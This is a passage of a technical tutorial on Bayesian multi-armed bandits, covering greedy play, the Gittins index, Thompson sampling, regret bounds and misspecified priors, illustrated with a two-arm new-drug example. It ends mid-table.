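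A greedy learner can also get stuck on an inferior arm that happens to pay off early. Russo and colleagues simulated three Bernoulli arms with means 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a uniform prior on each. If the worst arm pays off on its first two plays, its expected mean rises to 0.75 while the others remain at 0.5. Further plays bring the estimate close to 0.7, but this is still above 0.5, so the learner keeps playing that arm. In 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 rounds, the greedy learner's average regret per round did not go to zero.

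### Looking ahead

To do better, the learner has to consider the information a play provides as well as its reward. Even a crude rule that does this improves the result in the example. The learner starts with arm 2, switches to arm 1 for good if either of the first two plays fails, and otherwise plays arm 2 to the end.

In the good instance, the learner leaves after one play with probability 0.1 and after two plays with probability 0.09. Each later round then costs 0.4, so the regret is 0.4·[0.1·(T−1) + 0.09·(T−2)]. In the bad instance, the learner plays arm 2 once with probability 0.7, twice with probability 0.21 and in all T rounds with probability 0.09. The regret is 0.2·[0.7 + 0.42 + 0.09·T]. Weighting the two by 0.1 and 0.9 gives

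BR(T) = 0.0238·T + 0.19.

Greedy play has Bayesian regret 0.04·T, so the crude rule is better from T = 12 onwards. At T = 100, the crude rule's regret is about 2.57, against 4 for greedy play. With only a few rounds, too few remain after the test to make up for the reward lost during it.

The best test also depends on T. The table includes the earlier five-play trial and a rule that leaves arm 2 if any of the first three plays fails.

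| Rule | BR at T = 12 | BR at T = 100 | BR at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.48 | 4.00 | 40.0 |
| Leave on a failure in the first two plays | 0.48 | 2.57 | 24.0 |
| Leave on a failure in the first three plays | 0.40 | 1.78 | 15.9 |
| Five-play trial | 0.96 | 1.74 | 9.7 |

At T = 12, the two-play rule is ahead of greedy play by only 0.004. Regret still grows in proportion to T for all four rules, because each has a fixed chance of settling permanently on the wrong arm.

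A Bayes-optimal learner minimises Bayesian regret over all possible rules. Dynamic programming finds such a rule by working backwards. In the last round, the best choice is the arm with the highest expected mean, and this can be worked out in advance for every posterior the learner might have by then. With n rounds left, the value of a posterior is

V_n(posterior) = max over arms of [expected reward + expected V_{n−1}(updated posterior)].

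The posterior contains everything about the past that matters for the next choice of arm. For the new drug, the best learner plays arm 1 throughout if T is 8 or less and starts with arm 2 if T is 9 or more. There is no reason to postpone the test, since arm 1 gives no information and a later discovery leaves fewer rounds to use it. According to *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015), a 1956 paper solved the finite-horizon problem with one unknown arm.

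The number of possible posteriors grows rapidly with the number of unknown arms. For Bernoulli arms with Beta priors, each arm's counts of successes and failures determine the posterior. Over 100 rounds, two arms can produce about 4.6 million combinations of counts, which a laptop can handle. Ten arms can produce about 3·10^22. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) calls the exact solution intractable in most cases.

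Cserna and colleagues compromise by looking only a few rounds ahead and approximating the value of the posteriors at that point. The method performed well in their simulations with structured priors, such as the one for the ordered discounts.

### The Gittins index

For independent arms and discounted rewards, Gittins found an index that the learner can compute for each arm separately, which avoids the explosion in the number of posteriors. The learner then plays the arm with the highest index. Discounting here means that the game never ends and a reward t rounds from now counts γ^t as much as one today, with γ below 1.

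An arm's index is the value of λ at which the learner is indifferent between taking a known reward λ in every round and trying the arm first, with the option of switching to the known reward later. An uncertain arm's index is above its expected mean, because the learner can keep the arm if it turns out well and drop it otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the index of arm 2 in the example is above 0.51, although its expected mean is 0.36. The Gittins rule therefore starts with arm 2.

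*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) describes the advantage as breaking the curse of dimensionality, since one problem with K arms becomes K problems with one arm each. This works only if each arm stays unchanged while the learner plays the others. Correlated priors violate this condition, because a reward from one arm changes the posterior of another. A fixed number of rounds also violates it, because every play of one arm leaves fewer rounds to benefit from the rest.

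A finite-horizon version of the index, which also accounts for the number of rounds remaining, seems to perform almost as well as the optimal policy. Kaufmann compared the two for two Bernoulli arms with uniform priors, in a million simulated runs for horizons up to T = 70, and the results supported using the index as an approximation. However, the index still takes a lot of computation. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) recommends index rules over dynamic programming for two arms only from about T = 1,000, which is also the largest horizon for which Kaufmann reported being able to compute the index.

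Discounting also changes which strategy is best. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a learner following the optimal discounted rule eventually settles on a single arm and has a positive probability of settling on the wrong one. The risk is worth taking because the rewards from further tests would come too late to count for much. If regret is measured without discounting, this learner's regret can grow in proportion to T.

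### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling needs neither a horizon nor a discount factor. There are two ways to describe it:

- Compute the posterior probability that each arm is the best one, and play each arm with that probability.
- Draw one mean reward vector from the posterior, and play the arm that is best in that draw.

Drawing a mean vector from the posterior and playing its best arm is the same as playing each arm with the posterior probability that it is best. In the example, the good instance, where arm 2 is best, has prior weight 0.1, so the learner plays arm 2 with probability 0.1 in round one. The probability of playing arm 2 in round two rises to 0.25 if that play succeeds and falls to 1/64 if it fails. If the learner plays arm 1 in round one, the probability stays at 0.1.

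Thompson sampling draws a value for each arm's mean reward, not its next reward, and Russo and colleagues note that the two are commonly confused. Their example shows how the rule directs exploration. A learner with uniform priors has seen 600 successes in 1,000 plays of arm 1, 400 in 1,000 plays of arm 2, and 2 in 5 plays of arm 3. A greedy learner plays arm 1 and will hardly ever return to arm 3. An ε-greedy learner divides its random plays equally among the arms, although arm 2 has practically no chance of being best. Thompson sampling plays arms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

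Drawing a vector usually takes much less computation than finding the probability that each arm is best. With independent Beta or Gaussian priors, the learner draws one random number per arm and finds the largest. For a finite list of vectors, Slivkins notes that recomputing the posterior from the whole history takes time proportional to the length of the history times the length of the list. Updating the previous posterior instead takes time proportional to the length of the list in each round.

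Thompson sampling is not Bayes-optimal. If only one round remains, exploring has no value, but the rule explores anyway. With T = 1 in the example, its Bayesian regret is 0.054, compared with 0.04 for greedy play. Russo and colleagues describe a similar problem for a gambler who is passing time until friends arrive. If the machine has more arms than the gambler has plays, it is better to stay with the best of the first few than to keep looking for the very best. In a long run, Thompson sampling can instead explore too late. In the good instance, the learner plays arm 1 for nine rounds on average before it first tries arm 2, which adds 3.6 to its regret, whereas a Bayes-optimal learner would try arm 2 at once.

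### What Thompson sampling trades off

Thompson proposed his rule as a heuristic, without deriving it from an objective. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, found one that it optimises in each round. With two arms, let x be the expected reward in the next round, which the learner controls through its probability of playing each arm, and let M be the expected mean of the better arm. Thompson sampling chooses x to minimise

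(M − x)² + ν·x.

The squared term is small when the learner plays the arm that looks best. The other term pulls the learner towards the arm that looks worse, and its strength ν is the covariance between the difference of the two means and the sign of that difference. This covariance is large when the learner is unsure which arm is better and choosing the wrong one would lose a lot of reward.

In the example, M = 0.1·0.9 + 0.9·0.5 = 0.54 and ν = 0.108. The minimum is at x = M − ν/2 = 0.486, which is the expected reward from playing arm 2 with probability 0.1. Any rule that divides its plays between two arms with different expected means could be written in this form for some ν, since ν is twice the expected regret in the next round. But the result is informative for Thompson sampling because ν then measures uncertainty about which arm is best.

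Qu and colleagues argue that exploration should depend on the tension between reward now and information for later, rather than on uncertainty, which can be high even when there is no such tension. Suppose the posteriors for the mean rewards of two arms are Gaussian, with mean 1 and variance 100 for arm 1, and mean −1 and variance 0.01 for arm 2. Arm 1 has the higher expected reward and is also the one worth learning about, so there is no reason to play arm 2, but Thompson sampling still plays it with probability 0.42.

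For comparison, they derive the rule that minimises the sum of the squared expected regrets over all future rounds. This sum stays finite as T grows, and its square root times √T is an upper bound on Bayesian regret. If one arm is fully known, the solution is a simple formula. The learner plays the unknown arm with probability

min{1, E[max(D, 0)] / |E[D]|},

where D is the unknown arm's mean minus the known one's. In the example, D is 0.4 with probability 0.1 and −0.2 otherwise, so the learner plays arm 2 with probability 0.04/0.14, or about 0.29, in round one. After one success, it plays arm 2 with certainty. Thompson sampling is much more hesitant, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.25.

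In simulations with two Bernoulli arms and uniform priors, the new rule had 30 per cent less regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. A simpler version, which optimises only the current round and assumes the learner will use Thompson sampling afterwards, closed about 90 per cent of the gap between the two rules. The evidence is limited to short runs and simple problems, and the new rule minimises a bound on regret rather than regret itself. It also requires a dynamic program when both arms are unknown, whereas Thompson sampling needs only a draw from the posterior.

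Simpler changes can go badly wrong. Qu and colleagues proved that for every constant other than 1, multiplying ν by that constant makes the learner commit fully to one arm under some prior, even though the other arm may still be better.

### Approximate posteriors

For neural networks and other complex models, even drawing from the exact posterior takes too much computation, so the learner draws from an approximation, which often works. Russo and colleagues tested two common approximations on a route recommender that learns only whether each driver liked the route, and with both, regret per round went to zero.

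But a small error in the approximation can have a large effect on regret. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that regret can grow in proportion to T even if the approximation stays within a small fixed distance of the exact posterior in every round. They measure this distance with a family of divergences that includes both directions of the KL divergence. Errors can lead to too much exploration or too little.

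Suppose the bad instance holds and the exact posterior weight of the good instance shrinks towards zero, but its approximate weight never falls below 0.01. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation stays at about 0.01 or less. Yet the learner keeps playing arm 2 in one round out of a hundred, which adds an average of 0.002 regret per round for as long as the run lasts.

Suppose the good instance holds and the approximation rounds that instance's weight from 0.1 to zero. The learner plays arm 1 and gets no information, so the posterior stays the same in the next round. The KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior is only 0.105 in every round, but the learner loses 0.4 per round forever. A few plays of arm 2 would have corrected the exact posterior, but the learner never plays arm 2 under the approximation.

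Phan and colleagues also show both effects in a simulation with two Gaussian arms, whose true means are 0.6 and 0.5. The prior means are 0.1 and 0.9, so the prior favours the wrong arm. They multiplied the standard deviations of the exact posterior by 4.5 in one version and by 0.3 in another. Both versions had higher regret over 100 rounds than exact Thompson sampling, averaged over 1,000 runs. The learner with the inflated posterior played the worse arm too often, and the learner with the shrunken posterior almost always played it.

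These theorems describe what can happen with some approximation within the error limit, so they do not show that a particular method will fail. Too little exploration also has a simple fix, which is to pick an arm at random in round t with a probability such as 1/t and use the approximation otherwise. This adds only about ten random plays in the first 10,000 rounds, but over time every arm is played often enough for the exact posterior to identify the best one.

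Forced exploration works for error measures that make the approximation concentrate when the exact posterior does. One such measure is the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior, which variational inference, a widely used method, tries to minimise. Phan and colleagues proved that regret then grows more slowly than T, even if the permitted error is a large constant, but they did not recover the √T rate of exact Thompson sampling. Forced exploration cannot help if the approximation keeps exploring too much, because the learner already has enough data and still plays the worse arm.

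## What Thompson sampling guarantees when the prior is correct

If the prior is correct and the posterior is exact, Thompson sampling has Bayesian regret of order at most √(KT log T), whatever the prior is. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, proved this for rewards between 0 and 1. Their bound also covers priors that make the arms dependent, while an earlier bound of the same order required independent arms and rewards of 0 or 1. The proof below mostly follows Slivkins's short version.

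### The arm played and the best arm

Let a* be the best arm of the instance, and let H be the history before round t. The instance is a random draw from P, so a* is random too. Thompson sampling plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best one. If the posterior is correct, then for every arm a,

Pr(a_t = a | H) = Pr(a* = a | H).

So given the history, the arm played and the best arm have the same distribution, but they need not usually be the same arm. In round one of the new drug example, the learner plays arm 2 with probability 0.1, and arm 2 is the best arm with probability 0.1. These events are independent, so the learner plays the wrong arm with probability 0.18.

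The identity is useful because it applies to any score U(a, H) that depends only on the arm and the history. The score of the arm played and the score of the best arm have the same expected value:

E[U(a_t, H) | H] = E[U(a*, H) | H].

The mean reward μ(a) is not such a score, because it depends on the instance as well. Otherwise the regret would always be zero.

*Lecture 5* (Koehler, 2026) also shows that the expected regret in a round is the average amount by which the drawn mean of the chosen arm exceeds its true mean. This holds because, given the history, the mean vector that the learner draws has the same distribution as the true one, so their largest entries have the same expected value. In round one of the example, the learner draws the good instance with probability 0.1. Arm 2 then has a drawn mean of 0.9 but an expected true mean of 0.36, so the expected regret is 0.1·(0.9 − 0.36)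 = 0.054.

### The proof

For the score, take an upper confidence bound. If the learner has played arm a n times before round t, let

U(a) = average reward of arm a + √(2 log T / n),

and let L(a) be the average minus the same margin. Values above 1 become 1 and values below 0 become 0, and an arm without any plays gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.

The expected regret in round t is E[μ(a*) − μ(a_t)]. Adding U(a_t) and subtracting U(a*) leaves it unchanged, since both have the same expected value. This gives

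E[μ(a*) − μ(a_t)] = E[U(a_t) − μ(a_t)] + E[μ(a*) − U(a*)].

The difference U(a_t) − μ(a_t) is how far the upper bound for the arm played exceeds that arm's mean reward, and μ(a*) − U(a*) is how far the upper bound for the best arm falls below its mean reward.

The shortfall is positive only if the best arm's mean lies above its upper confidence bound, which is rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent rewards misses the mean by more than √(2 log T / n) with probability at most 2/T⁴. However, the number of plays depends on the rewards, because a learner tends to abandon an arm after bad luck. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that the inequality for a fixed sample size does not apply directly for this reason. We can instead require the interval to hold for every arm and every number of plays from 1 to T. Summing the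 failure probabilities, this fails with probability at most 2K/T³. A failure adds at most 1 to the regret per round, so the shortfalls add at most 2K/T² to the Bayesian regret over the whole run.

The **overestimate** is at most the width of the interval when the intervals contain the true means, because μ(a_t) is then at least L(a_t). Interval failures again add at most 2K/T² in total.

**The sum of the widths.** An arm's interval has width 1 at its first play. After j plays, the width is at most 2√(2 log T / j). Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, the widths for an arm with N_a plays add up to at most 1 + 4√(2·N_a·log T). The plays of all arms add up to T, and the sum of the square roots √N_a is largest when every arm has T/K plays, in which case it equals √(KT). For 2 ≤ T and K ≤ T, this gives

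BR(T) ≤ 4√(2KT log T) + 2K.

Regret in a round can thus be high only if the learner plays an arm with a wide interval. This cannot happen often, because each play narrows the interval. Russo and Van Roy use somewhat wider intervals and get a regret bound of 4√(KT(2 + 6 log T)) + 2·min{K, T}.

### Confidence bounds that the learner never computes

UCB algorithms play the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. The proof for UCB is almost the same, but it replaces the identity with the inequality U(a_t) ≥ U(a*), which holds because a_t maximizes U. The inequality is true on every instance, so UCB needs no prior. For Thompson sampling, U(a_t) and U(a*) are equal only on average over instances drawn from the prior. In *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) state the UCB result for a fixed unknown instance and the Thompson sampling result for an instance drawn at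 random from the prior. Bounds for Thompson sampling on fixed instances exist for some priors, but they need different proofs.

Thompson sampling doesn't have to compute confidence bounds. U and L appear only in the proof, and any other function of the arm and the history could replace U. Russo and Van Roy conclude that the regret of a UCB algorithm depends on the confidence bounds its designer chose, while Thompson sampling does as well as the best possible choice of bounds allows. This matters most when arms are dependent and tight confidence bounds are hard to design. They think this is probably the main reason Thompson sampling had much lower regret than several recent UCB algorithms in their simulations.

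Each interval in the proof above uses only rewards from its own arm. A learner with a correlated prior may also learn about an arm from the other arms' rewards and so need far fewer plays, but the proof does not account for this.

### Where the sampling assumption enters

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every fixed mean reward vector, and the bound on the sum of the widths holds for every sequence of arms. Neither involves a prior. The sampling assumption enters the proof in one line:

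Pr(a_t = a | H) = Pr(a* = a | H).

The learner computes the left side from its own prior P′, but the right side depends on the distribution P that generated the instance. They are equal if the learner's posterior is the true conditional distribution of μ given the history. A wrong prior can break the equality, and so can a wrong reward model or an approximate posterior. Without the equality, the expected regret in a round has an additional part, the mismatch:

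E[μ(a*) − μ(a_t)] = E[U(a_t) − μ(a_t)] + E[μ(a*) − U(a*)] + E[U(a*) − U(a_t)].

The new drug example shows the effect of the mismatch. The good instance still has probability 0.1 under P, but the learner's prior P′ may give it a different probability. Let the score U be the highest mean each arm can have, which is 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2. The best arm's mean then equals its score in both instances, so the shortfall is zero. In round one, the other two parts are as follows.

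| Weight of "good" under P′ | Expected overestimate | Mismatch | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0396 | 0.0401 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.054 | 0 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.16 | 0.11 |

The learner with weight 0.001 has less regret in round one than the learner with the correct prior, because it hardly explores. But almost all of its regret comes from the mismatch, and the proof doesn't limit how long that can last. Unlike an overestimate, which arises only when the learner plays arm 2 and gains information, the mismatch arises while the learner plays arm 1 and gains none, so the mismatch is unchanged in the next round. In the good instance, this learner plays arm 1 for 999 rounds on average before it first tries arm 2, which adds about 400 to its regret. With the correct prior, the delay adds only 3.6.

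For the learner with weight 0.5, the mismatch is negative. The arm it plays has a higher expected score than the best arm, as under UCB, so the overestimate alone still bounds the regret in this round. The learner explores too much and has about twice the regret of the learner with the correct prior, but it gets information about arm 2 in half of its first rounds.

### Removing the logarithm

The factor √(log T) comes from the demand that every interval hold in every round. Bubeck and Liu dropped this demand and proved that for every correct prior,

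BR(T) ≤ 14√(KT).

They used the same identity but a different upper confidence bound:

U(a) = average reward of arm a + √(log₊(T/(Kn)) / n),

where log₊(x) is log x for x ≥ 1 and zero otherwise. The margin now shrinks faster as the number of plays n grows. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the old margin is 0.43 after 100 plays and 0.14 after 1,000. The new one is 0.15 after 100 plays and zero from 1,000 plays onwards.

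This removes the logarithm from the sum of the margins. The term log(T/(Kn)) is large only during an arm's early plays, which are too few to dominate the sum. Replacing the sum with an integral shows that one arm's margins after its first play add up to at most √(2π)·√(T/K), no matter how often the learner plays it. The total over all K arms is therefore at most about 2.5√(KT). With the old margin, each arm's total had an extra factor of √(log T).

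With the smaller margin, the upper bound falls below the true mean much more often. Once an arm has T/K plays, its upper bound is its average reward, which is below the true mean about half the time. But by then the average is usually within about √(K/T) of the true mean, so the shortfalls are small. Bubeck and Liu proved that the expected shortfall is at most 6√(K/T) per round, or 6√(KT) over the run. The overestimates contribute at most another 7.6√(KT).

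Bubeck and Liu modelled the new margin on the one in MOSS. Changing the confidence bound in a UCB algorithm such as MOSS changes how the learner plays. Thompson sampling uses the confidence bound only in the proof, so their regret bound applies to exactly the same algorithm as the regret bound with the logarithm.

The upper bound now grows at the same rate as the lower bound of √(KT)/20 for some priors, but the constants 14 and 1/20 still differ by a factor of 280. Lattimore and Szepesvári reduced this to about 28 by proving that Thompson sampling has Bayesian regret of at most √(2KT). Their proof uses no confidence bounds. It measures the uncertainty about the best arm by

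S = 2·Σ √p_a, summed over the arms,

where p_a is the posterior probability that arm a is the best one. S is 2√K when all arms are equally likely to be best and 2 when the learner is certain. For Thompson sampling with a correct prior, in every round,

(expected regret)² ≤ √K · (expected decrease in S).

High expected regret in a round is therefore possible only if the learner also expects to learn a lot about which arm is best. The expected decreases add up to less than 2√K over the whole run, so the squares of the expected regrets add up to at most 2K. Total regret over T rounds is then largest when the expected regret is the same in every round, which gives a bound of √(2KT). The sampling assumption is needed here too, because it gives Thompson sampling the right probabilities for playing each arm and makes the decrease the learner expects equal to the average decrease in actual runs.

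Lattimore and Szepesvári use priors over whole sequences of rewards, but the argument also applies when the best arm is the one with the highest mean. Their minimax argument did not construct a learner for adversarial bandits. In *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio*, Zimmert and Lattimore (2019) found an efficient algorithm whose worst-case regret exceeds √(2KT) by at most a constant times K. The algorithm is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that uses no prior. Zimmert and Lattimore also proved that the standard regret bound for mirror descent still holds if a Bayesian update replaces the usual one, which for K-armed bandits gives Thompson sampling.

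The improved constants matter in practice. The table compares the bounds for 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, where regret cannot exceed 10,000.

| Result | Bound on Bayesian regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Russo and Van Roy | at most 4√(KT(2 + 6 log T)) + 2K | 9,590 |
| Proof above, narrower intervals | at most 4√(2KT log T) + 2K | 5,450 |
| Bubeck and Liu | at most 14√(KT) | 4,430 |
| Lattimore and Szepesvári | at most √(2KT) | 447 |
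| Lower bound, for some priors | at least √(KT)/20 | 16 |

Russo and Van Roy's bound shows how fast regret can grow with K and T, but at this horizon it rules out almost no values of regret. Only Lattimore and Szepesvári's bound is small enough to be informative here.

### Helpful and useless priors

A regret bound that holds for every correct prior has to cover the hardest one, so it cannot be small for the easy ones. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 447 whichever prior is correct. One prior might make it certain that arm 1 is the best, even though the means themselves are uncertain. Thompson sampling then plays arm 1 in every round and has no regret. Under another prior, a randomly chosen arm might be better than the rest by an amount that is barely detectable in 10,000 rounds.

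A publisher therefore can't use the bound to decide whether data on past headlines are worth collecting, because the bound would be the same with or without them, even though the data might produce a much more informative prior. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, describe this as a general weakness of regret bounds. They distinguish hard knowledge, which limits the possible reward distributions to some family, from soft knowledge about which members of the family are more likely. Almost all earlier bounds depended only on hard knowledge.

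The same weakness appears within a single run. After 5,000 of the 10,000 rounds, the learner can treat its posterior as a new prior for the remaining rounds. The bound for those rounds is √(2·10·5,000), or about 316, even if the learner is already almost certain which arm is best. To reflect what the learner knows, a bound has to depend on the prior. Russo and Van Roy derived one that goes to zero as the prior probability that a particular arm is best approaches one. Bubeck and Liu proved that, for priors with some special supports, regret stays below a fixed limit however long the run lasts.

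## The prior's support: which reward vectors are possible

The prior's support is the set of mean reward vectors that the learner considers possible, and the learner rules out all others. Formally, it is the smallest closed set of vectors with probability one. When the prior is over a finite list of vectors, the support consists of those with positive weight. In the new drug example, these are (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.3).

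If the prior has a density, a vector belongs to the support when every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. The density may be zero at the vector. For example, Beta(2, 2) has density zero at 0 and 1, but every interval around either point has positive probability, so the support is all of [0, 1]. If a shop is certain that a 10 per cent discount sells at least as well as a 5 per cent one, the support of its prior excludes half of the unit square.

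### Zero weight stays zero

Bayes' rule multiplies a reward vector's old weight by a likelihood, so a weight of zero stays zero whatever rewards are observed. If the prior has a density, the same holds for any region with prior probability zero, because the region's posterior probability is an integral over the prior.

Suppose the learner gives the good instance a prior weight of 0 instead of 0.1. A thousand successes in a row on arm 2 would multiply the odds of the good instance by 3^1000, but the odds would still be zero. With a tiny but positive weight, enough successes would eventually bring the posterior weight close to 1, though the learner could lose a lot of reward before then. Data cannot correct a wrong exclusion, so the learner would have to change the prior to give the excluded vectors some weight.

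### Known means in an unknown order

Correct exclusions can be very useful. In the earlier example of two Gaussian arms with known means μ* and μ* − Δ in an unknown order, the support contains just two vectors. Let the learner give each a weight of 1/2. Bubeck and Liu proved that Thompson sampling, after playing each arm once, has regret of at most

Δ + 578/Δ

for every T. Without such knowledge, regret has to grow at least as fast as log T.

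Regret stays bounded because every play of either arm provides the same average amount of evidence about which of the two vectors is true. After t rounds, the log-odds of the wrong order are about −tΔ²/2, with random fluctuations of order Δ√t. Once t is well above 1/Δ², the fluctuations are comparatively small and the probability of playing the worse arm falls exponentially. The expected number of wrong plays over all rounds is therefore finite and proportional to 1/Δ². Each wrong play loses Δ on average, so the expected total loss is proportional to 1/Δ. The learner never has to return to the worse arm to check it, since the better arm's rewards also provide evidence of the order.

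The bound holds for each of the two orders, not just on average. The learner's likelihood assumes Gaussian rewards, but the bound only requires that their tails be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance 1, which is true of all rewards between 0 and 1.

The constant 578 is very loose. For Δ = 0.1, the bound is about 5,780, and a learner that always played the worse arm would need 57,800 rounds to lose that much. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, had already found a simple policy with regret of at most Δ + 16/Δ. Thompson sampling did better than this policy in Bubeck and Liu's small simulation. No policy can improve on the 1/Δ rate, because when the gap is small and the run is long, every policy has regret of at least about 1/(4Δ) under one of the two orders, even if it sees both arms' rewards in every round.

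The learner doesn't need to know the gap exactly. Bubeck and colleagues also achieved bounded regret for any number of arms when the learner knows the best mean and some ε no larger than the smallest gap. But if their simple two-arm policy uses ε in place of the true gap Δ, its regret is of order Δ/ε² instead of 1/Δ. This is a hundred times as large when Δ is 0.2 and ε is 0.02.

### An arm that gives no information

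The support in the new drug example also has only two vectors, but both have the same mean reward for arm 1. Thompson sampling therefore has to keep testing arm 2 in the bad instance, where arm 1 is the better arm.

A rough calculation shows how often. Each play of arm 2 in the bad instance lowers the log-odds of the good instance by an average of

kl(0.3, 0.9) = 0.7·ln 7 − 0.3·ln 3 = 1.03.

After n plays of arm 2, the odds of the good instance are about (1/9)·e^(−1.03n), which is roughly the probability that the learner plays arm 2 in the next round. The average wait for another play is about 9·e^(1.03n) rounds. This wait reaches T when n is about (ln T)/1.03, apart from a constant from the initial odds. At T = 10,000, that is about 9 plays and a regret of 1.8. Multiplying T by ten adds about two more plays.

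*Thompson Sampling for Complex Online Problems* (Gopalan, Mannor and Mansour, 2013) applies this reasoning to any finite list of vectors that includes the true one. Whenever the learner plays an arm on which a false vector differs from the true one, the evidence against the false vector grows on average by a KL divergence. Once that evidence totals about ln T, the learner hardly ever draws the vector again. The paper uses this argument to prove that, with high probability, the number of plays of inferior arms is at most a constant plus a multiple of ln T.

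No learner can avoid such tests. Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, consider two instances with Gaussian rewards in which one arm has the same mean and the other is either worse or better by Δ. If a learner's regret is R in the instance where the uninformative arm is best, its regret in the other instance is at least

(TΔ/2)·e^(−4ΔR) − R.

Therefore, if R stays bounded as T grows, the other regret grows in proportion to T. The learner in this problem knows the gap exactly, so knowing the gap is not enough for bounded regret.

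Lattimore and Munos also give a general condition under which regret can stay bounded, which is that the best arm can be identified from its own rewards alone. This means that, for some ε > 0, the arm is best in every vector in the support that puts its mean within ε of the true value. Their algorithm discards the vectors that do not fit the data and plays the arm with the highest mean in any remaining vector. It uses the support but no prior weights.

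Their motivating example is a company that decides each week whether to buy a new kind of advertising and already knows its returns without the advertising. If the advertising is worthwhile, each purchase helps confirm this, and regret can stay bounded. If it is not, the company has to keep testing it. The new drug example has the same structure, so bounded regret is possible in the good instance but not in the bad one.

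Thompson sampling does not achieve bounded regret in the good instance. Let w be the posterior weight of the good instance before some round. The learner plays arm 1 with probability 1 − w, so the probability that the instance is good and the learner plays arm 1 is the average of w·(1 − w), as is the probability that the instance is bad and the learner plays arm 2. The good instance has prior weight 0.1 and the bad one 0.9, so the learner is exactly nine times as likely to play the wrong arm in the good instance as in the bad one. Its regret in the good instance therefore also grows with log T, at about 3.5·ln T. The growth comes from rare runs of early failures, after which the learner waits a very long time before it tries arm 2 again.

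### A true mean outside the support

Now suppose arm 2's true mean is 0.6. The new drug is better than the established treatment, but the learner's support allows only 0.3 and 0.9. A success still adds ln 3 to the log-odds of 0.9, and a failure still subtracts ln 7. With 60 per cent successes, the average change per play is

0.6·ln 3 − 0.4·ln 7 = −0.119.

The learner therefore becomes more and more certain that the mean is 0.3. After 60 successes in 100 plays, the posterior odds of 0.9 against 0.3 are about 1 to 1.35 million. The data fit 0.3 very badly too, but the posterior only compares the vectors in the support with each other.

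By the same rough calculation as before, the learner plays arm 2 about (ln T)/0.119 times, or 77 times in 10,000 rounds. It plays arm 1 in almost all the others and loses 0.1 each time, so its regret is close to 1,000 and keeps growing in proportion to T. Forced exploration can help a learner whose approximate posterior explores too little, but it does not help here, because more plays of arm 2 would only make the learner more certain of 0.3.

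Whether a wrong support does lasting harm depends on the true mean. If arm 2's true mean is m, the log-odds change by m·ln 3 − (1 − m)·ln 7 per play on average, which is zero at m = ln 7 / ln 21 ≈ 0.64.

| True mean of arm 2 | Average change in the log-odds of 0.9 | Learner settles on | Arm played in the long run | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.576 | 0.3 | Arm 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | −0.271 | 0.3 | Arm 1 | 0.05 |
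| 0.60 | −0.119 | 0.3 | Arm 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.63 | −0.028 | 0.3 | Arm 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | +0.033 | 0.9 | Arm 2 | 0 |
| 0.80 | +0.490 | 0.9 | Arm 2 | 0 |

None of these means is in the support, but only those between 0.5 and about 0.64 cause a permanent loss. At 0.8, the learner settles on the wrong value but still plays the best arm.

The table describes long-run behavior, which can take a very long time to appear just above the threshold. At 0.65, the log-odds rise by only 0.033 per play on average, while a single failure lowers them by 1.95. A few early failures can therefore keep the learner on arm 1 for thousands of rounds before it tries arm 2 again.

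### The closest supported value

The average change in the log-odds is a difference between two KL divergences:

m·ln 3 − (1 − m)·ln 7 = kl(m, 0.3) − kl(m, 0.9).

As data on an arm accumulate, belief therefore moves to the supported value closest to the true mean in KL divergence. This rule comes from a 1966 result by Berk. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) uses it to work out the long-run behavior of Thompson sampling when neither of its two candidate models is true.

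The closest value in KL divergence need not be the closest on the number line. A true mean of 0.6 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, but kl(0.6, 0.3) is 0.19 and kl(0.6, 0.9) is 0.31, so 0.3 is closer in KL divergence. A drug with mean 0.9 would rarely fail, so failures in 40 per cent of the plays are strong evidence against that mean. If the support is an interval and the true mean lies above it, the posterior concentrates at the upper end.

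With several arms, the closest vector is the ν in the support that minimises

Σ N_a·kl(μ(a), ν(a)), summed over the arms,

where N_a is the number of plays of arm a. The closest vector therefore depends on which arms the learner plays, and the learner's choice of arm depends on what it believes. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for such situations. The action must be optimal given the belief, and the belief must be the closest one given the data that the action produces. Playing arm 1 while believing in 0.3 meets both conditions, because rewards from arm 1 fit both vectors equally well.

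### When choices and beliefs feed each other

The support that gives bounded regret when it is correct can cause permanent losses when it is wrong. Suppose the learner believes that the means of two Gaussian arms are 0.6 and 0.5 in an unknown order. A reward above the midpoint, 0.55, then counts in favour of the arm that gave it. The changes in the table are to the learner's log-odds that arm 1 is better, which is true in every case.

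| True means | Average change per play of arm 1 | Average change per play of arm 2 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | +0.005 | +0.005 | Plays arm 1 |
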